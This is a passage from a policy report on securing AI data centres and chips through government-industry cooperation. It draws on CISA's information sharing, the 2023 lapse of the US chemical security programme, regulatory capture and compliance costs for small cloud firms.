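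Data centres also depend on water utilities, which their security plans may not mention. American Security Project reports that most water systems serving big data centre clusters are small utilities with few IT staff. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has separate arrangements for water and information technology, but no federal body covers the connection between them.

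Dividing responsibility among too many agencies can also cause problems. GAO found in 2023 that 14 federal agencies used 11 methods to share cyber threat information with infrastructure companies. Participants in a later GAO review complained that overlapping regulations created redundant work.

Space companies have no lead agency of their own, but Sam Visner, who chairs their information-sharing body, says officials have worked very closely with it, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). However, cooperation that depends on the interest of particular officials may not survive their departure.

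### Legal protection and useful replies

Companies share information more freely when the law protects it. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecoms networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the hackers and shared information with 80 other countries. The Act's contribution is a law firm's judgement, and nobody knows how much the companies would have shared without it.

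The Act's brief lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing, as Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also reports. But Wiley Rein notes that Congress later renewed the Act retroactively, as some companies may have expected. A lapse of several years could have a much larger effect.

Companies also want something in return for the information they share. Carr reports that both sides mainly expect timely warnings they can act on, which official reviews can delay. Defense Daily's *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports* adds complaints about slow replies and not knowing whom to contact at CISA.

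The best evidence of what companies value comes from the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that regulated security at dangerous US chemical sites from 2007 to 2023. CISA required the sites to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that officials and companies considered the loss of these checks the biggest security problem for the sites since the programme ended. CISA spent about $500,000 a year to check roughly 500,000 people continuously, or about $1 per person each year.

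Companies usually report when the law requires it, as it does for holders of dangerous radioactive sources, even if they get little in return. Useful replies from the government matter most where a company can choose to stop sending information.

### Staff who know the subject

Companies told Carr that they shared information more readily with people they knew and trusted. Those relationships take years to build, and a government can lose them quickly. GAO found that CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Companies said they had less contact with the agency about security weaknesses after the people they knew left.

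CISA shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk. The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) published a letter in August asking GAO to examine how the cuts had affected the agency's work. If CISA ran a new data centre programme, it would have fewer experts to draw on than it had two years ago.

Skilled staff still need legal powers. In fiscal 2024 CISA had filled 96% of its chemical security posts, but the programme had already lapsed, so its inspectors could visit only sites that invited them.

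Companies' technical skill isn't enough either. Carr describes a 2010 GAO study in which the information technology sector largely met the government's expectations on technical expertise but not on any of nine other measures. It showed little or no commitment to carrying out agreed plans and good practices, while the other four sectors did much better. The findings are old, but they are worrying for data centre security because data centre operators often belong to the IT sector.

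### What outside inspectors find

Until July 2023 CISA inspected about 160 chemical sites a month and found security gaps on more than a third of its visits, according to Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Murray ran the programme, so she had an interest in defending it. Officials described ordinary gaps to GAO, such as unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks. Unregulated data centres probably have at least as many gaps, because the chemical sites were already regulated and their owners had good reason to fix such problems before a visit.

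It is harder to show how much safer the inspections made the sites. HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, which presents CISA's case, says the programme improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average. But GAO found in 2018 that the programme's performance measure didn't capture how much less vulnerable a site became once inspectors had verified its defences, so a 60% higher score may not mean that risk fell by the same amount.

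Outside inspectors can also be wrong in the same way as the company, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

### The lapse of the chemical programme

Congress had to renew the chemical programme every few years. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul objected in the Senate, and the programme expired on 28 July. Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He is now blocking a long renewal of the information-sharing Act.

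| | Before the lapse | After the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Security plans | Compulsory at about 3,200 high-risk sites | The owner decides |
| Inspections | About 160 a month | Only if the site asks |
| Checks against the terrorist watchlist | About 9,000 names a month | None through the programme |
| Reports of dangerous chemicals | Compulsory above set amounts | No longer required |

Owners could keep their fences and cameras, but the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) points out that someone has to monitor the cameras, and owners could now decide that this cost too much. CISA still offered free advice and visits through ChemLock, a voluntary scheme, but Murray wrote after four months that it was "in no way a replacement".

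By then CISA no longer had an accurate national picture of where the dangerous chemicals were. Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired them. Two months later CISA put the total at more than 900 missed inspections and 54,000 unchecked people, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*. These figures are close to six times the old monthly rates, so they estimate how much work stopped and don't measure the harm that followed.

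By Murray's figures, the checks had identified just over ten people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years, or roughly one every nine months. At that rate, the expected number missed would be less than 0.5 in the first four months without checks and about four in the three years to mid-2026. Murray's view that CISA would probably have caught a known or suspected terrorist in those first four months is therefore doubtful.

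Three years after the lapse, nobody can say with confidence whether the sites are less safe. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects on security. When GAO asked for the old inspection data, CISA no longer had it in a form that auditors could readily review. Paul's prediction is difficult to test because the government also stopped collecting much of the information that would have revealed a problem.

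The lapse also weakened voluntary cooperation, because CISA had used the incident reports that sites were required to file to keep its voluntary advice up to date. The Congressional Research Service also found that some regulated industries do more voluntary work with the government. Offshore oil and gas companies, for example, cooperate more on risks and standards than some less regulated parts of their industry.

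GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. CISA officials told GAO that they didn't know how many sites would join, what the checks would cost or how to protect the personal data. They also hadn't formally assessed whether CISA had the legal power to run the checks. If Congress wants staff checks at data centres, it should make that power permanent and keep it separate from any rules on fences and cameras. It should also say what happens to the files if the scheme ends, so that they aren't left exposed to intruders, as the chemical sites' records were.

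A lasting programme can also go out of date. Brian Harrell, a former Homeland Security official, complained to HS Today that the chemical standards had barely changed since 2007 and that those for cyber security were "lackluster". Each time the programme came up for renewal, he said, everyone agreed that the standards needed updating, but the department then failed to update them. The threat of expiry evidently didn't prompt the department to act. Congress could make the powers permanent and set deadlines for reviewing the standards, with the old ones staying in force if a review is late.

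Deadlines alone may not be enough. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its final rule on reporting cyber incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

### Capture of the regulator

In regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later. Companies also send most of the experts to many technical meetings.

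Harrell said the chemical sector "loves this regulation", but this is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a company that has already paid for guards and alarms has a legitimate reason to want its competitors to pay for them too. Standards that hardly change for 16 years are a stronger sign, though an overworked agency could also fail to update them. The European Commission's adoption of the industry's confidentiality clause for data centres is a clearer sign.

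Regulatory capture is fairly likely with AI chips because so few companies understand the hardware. Suppose the Commerce Department asks Nvidia to help write the rules for location checks, and the final rule accepts only a method that works on Nvidia's chips. The rule would hinder smugglers, but it would also hinder Nvidia's competitor AMD. The department could avoid this by specifying a result, such as proof that the chip is within 1,000 km of its registered site, and paying independent testers to decide which methods achieve it. It could also publish each company's proposed wording next to the final text, so outsiders could see which parts each company wrote.

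The danger is greater because Commerce both promotes and polices chip exports. An official whose minister wants more sales may hesitate to report that a major buyer's records are inconsistent, so the inspectors should answer to someone who isn't responsible for sales.

### Rules that shut out smaller firms

Paul's main objection to the chemical programme was that it protected big companies from competition. In a speech to the Senate, he said the burden of complying created "unsurmountable barriers to entry". Costs that don't depend on a company's size do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If complying with a rule costs $2 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork, a cloud company with 100,000 chips pays $20 per chip and a neocloud with 2,000 chips pays $1,000.

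His argument was weaker against the chemical programme itself. CISA classed only about 7% of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of the dangerous chemicals they held, so most small users were outside the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) shows that some regulated sites did face duplicate work, since at least 550 of the 3,300 were also under other federal programmes.

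It would be tempting to exempt small data centre companies, but the Gordon-Loeb model shows why that can be a mistake. Suppose a neocloud hosts a copy of the developer's model and would itself lose only $250 million if someone stole it:

z = 10 × (√10 − 1) ≈ 22

The neocloud would spend about $22 million and accept a 12.6% chance of theft, twice the developer's, so a thief would prefer to attack the neocloud. A theft would still cost other people $3 billion, so the best amount to spend would be about $104 million, almost as much as for the developer.

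The rules should therefore depend on what a site holds rather than the size of the company that runs it. A neocloud that only answers questions with an old model might need little more than good locks and software updates, while one that hosts a leading model should meet the same standard as Microsoft. Governments can reduce the cost for small companies by providing some services themselves, as CISA did with its checks at $1 per person. Larger companies could share inspection reports with smaller ones that use the same contractors. A neocloud that still can't afford to protect a leading model shouldn't host one.

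### Which conditions each model needs most

All the forms of cooperation benefit from every one of these conditions, but each is especially vulnerable to the absence of one or two.

| Model | What it needs most | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Useful replies and legal protection | Companies read the warnings but send none |
| Voluntary standards | Aligned incentives | Careful companies comply and careless ones don't |
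| A chip maker's checks on its own customers | Independent checks | The maker overlooks problems at its best customers |
| Co-regulation | Lasting legal authority and independent checks | Companies delay the rules or write weak ones |
| Conditional access to chips, land or contracts | Independent checks and stable terms | Companies take the benefit and neglect the security |
| Protection by the state | Skilled staff and clear responsibility | Help arrives late or goes to the wrong site |
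| A joint project of companies and governments | Clear responsibility and lasting legal authority | The partners argue in an emergency or leave after an election |

Regulatory capture is most dangerous under co-regulation, because companies write the first draft of the rules. Smaller firms are most at risk of being excluded from conditional access and state protection, because officials find it easier to deal with a few large companies than with hundreds of neoclouds.

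The United States currently has particular trouble with lasting authority and skilled staff. Contracts can partly make up for the lack of lasting authority. For example, a data centre's lease on federal land can require outside inspections for 20 years, even if a related security programme lapses. But contracts can't replace the skilled staff the government has lost, because somebody in government has to understand the inspection reports and notice when a company stops sending them.
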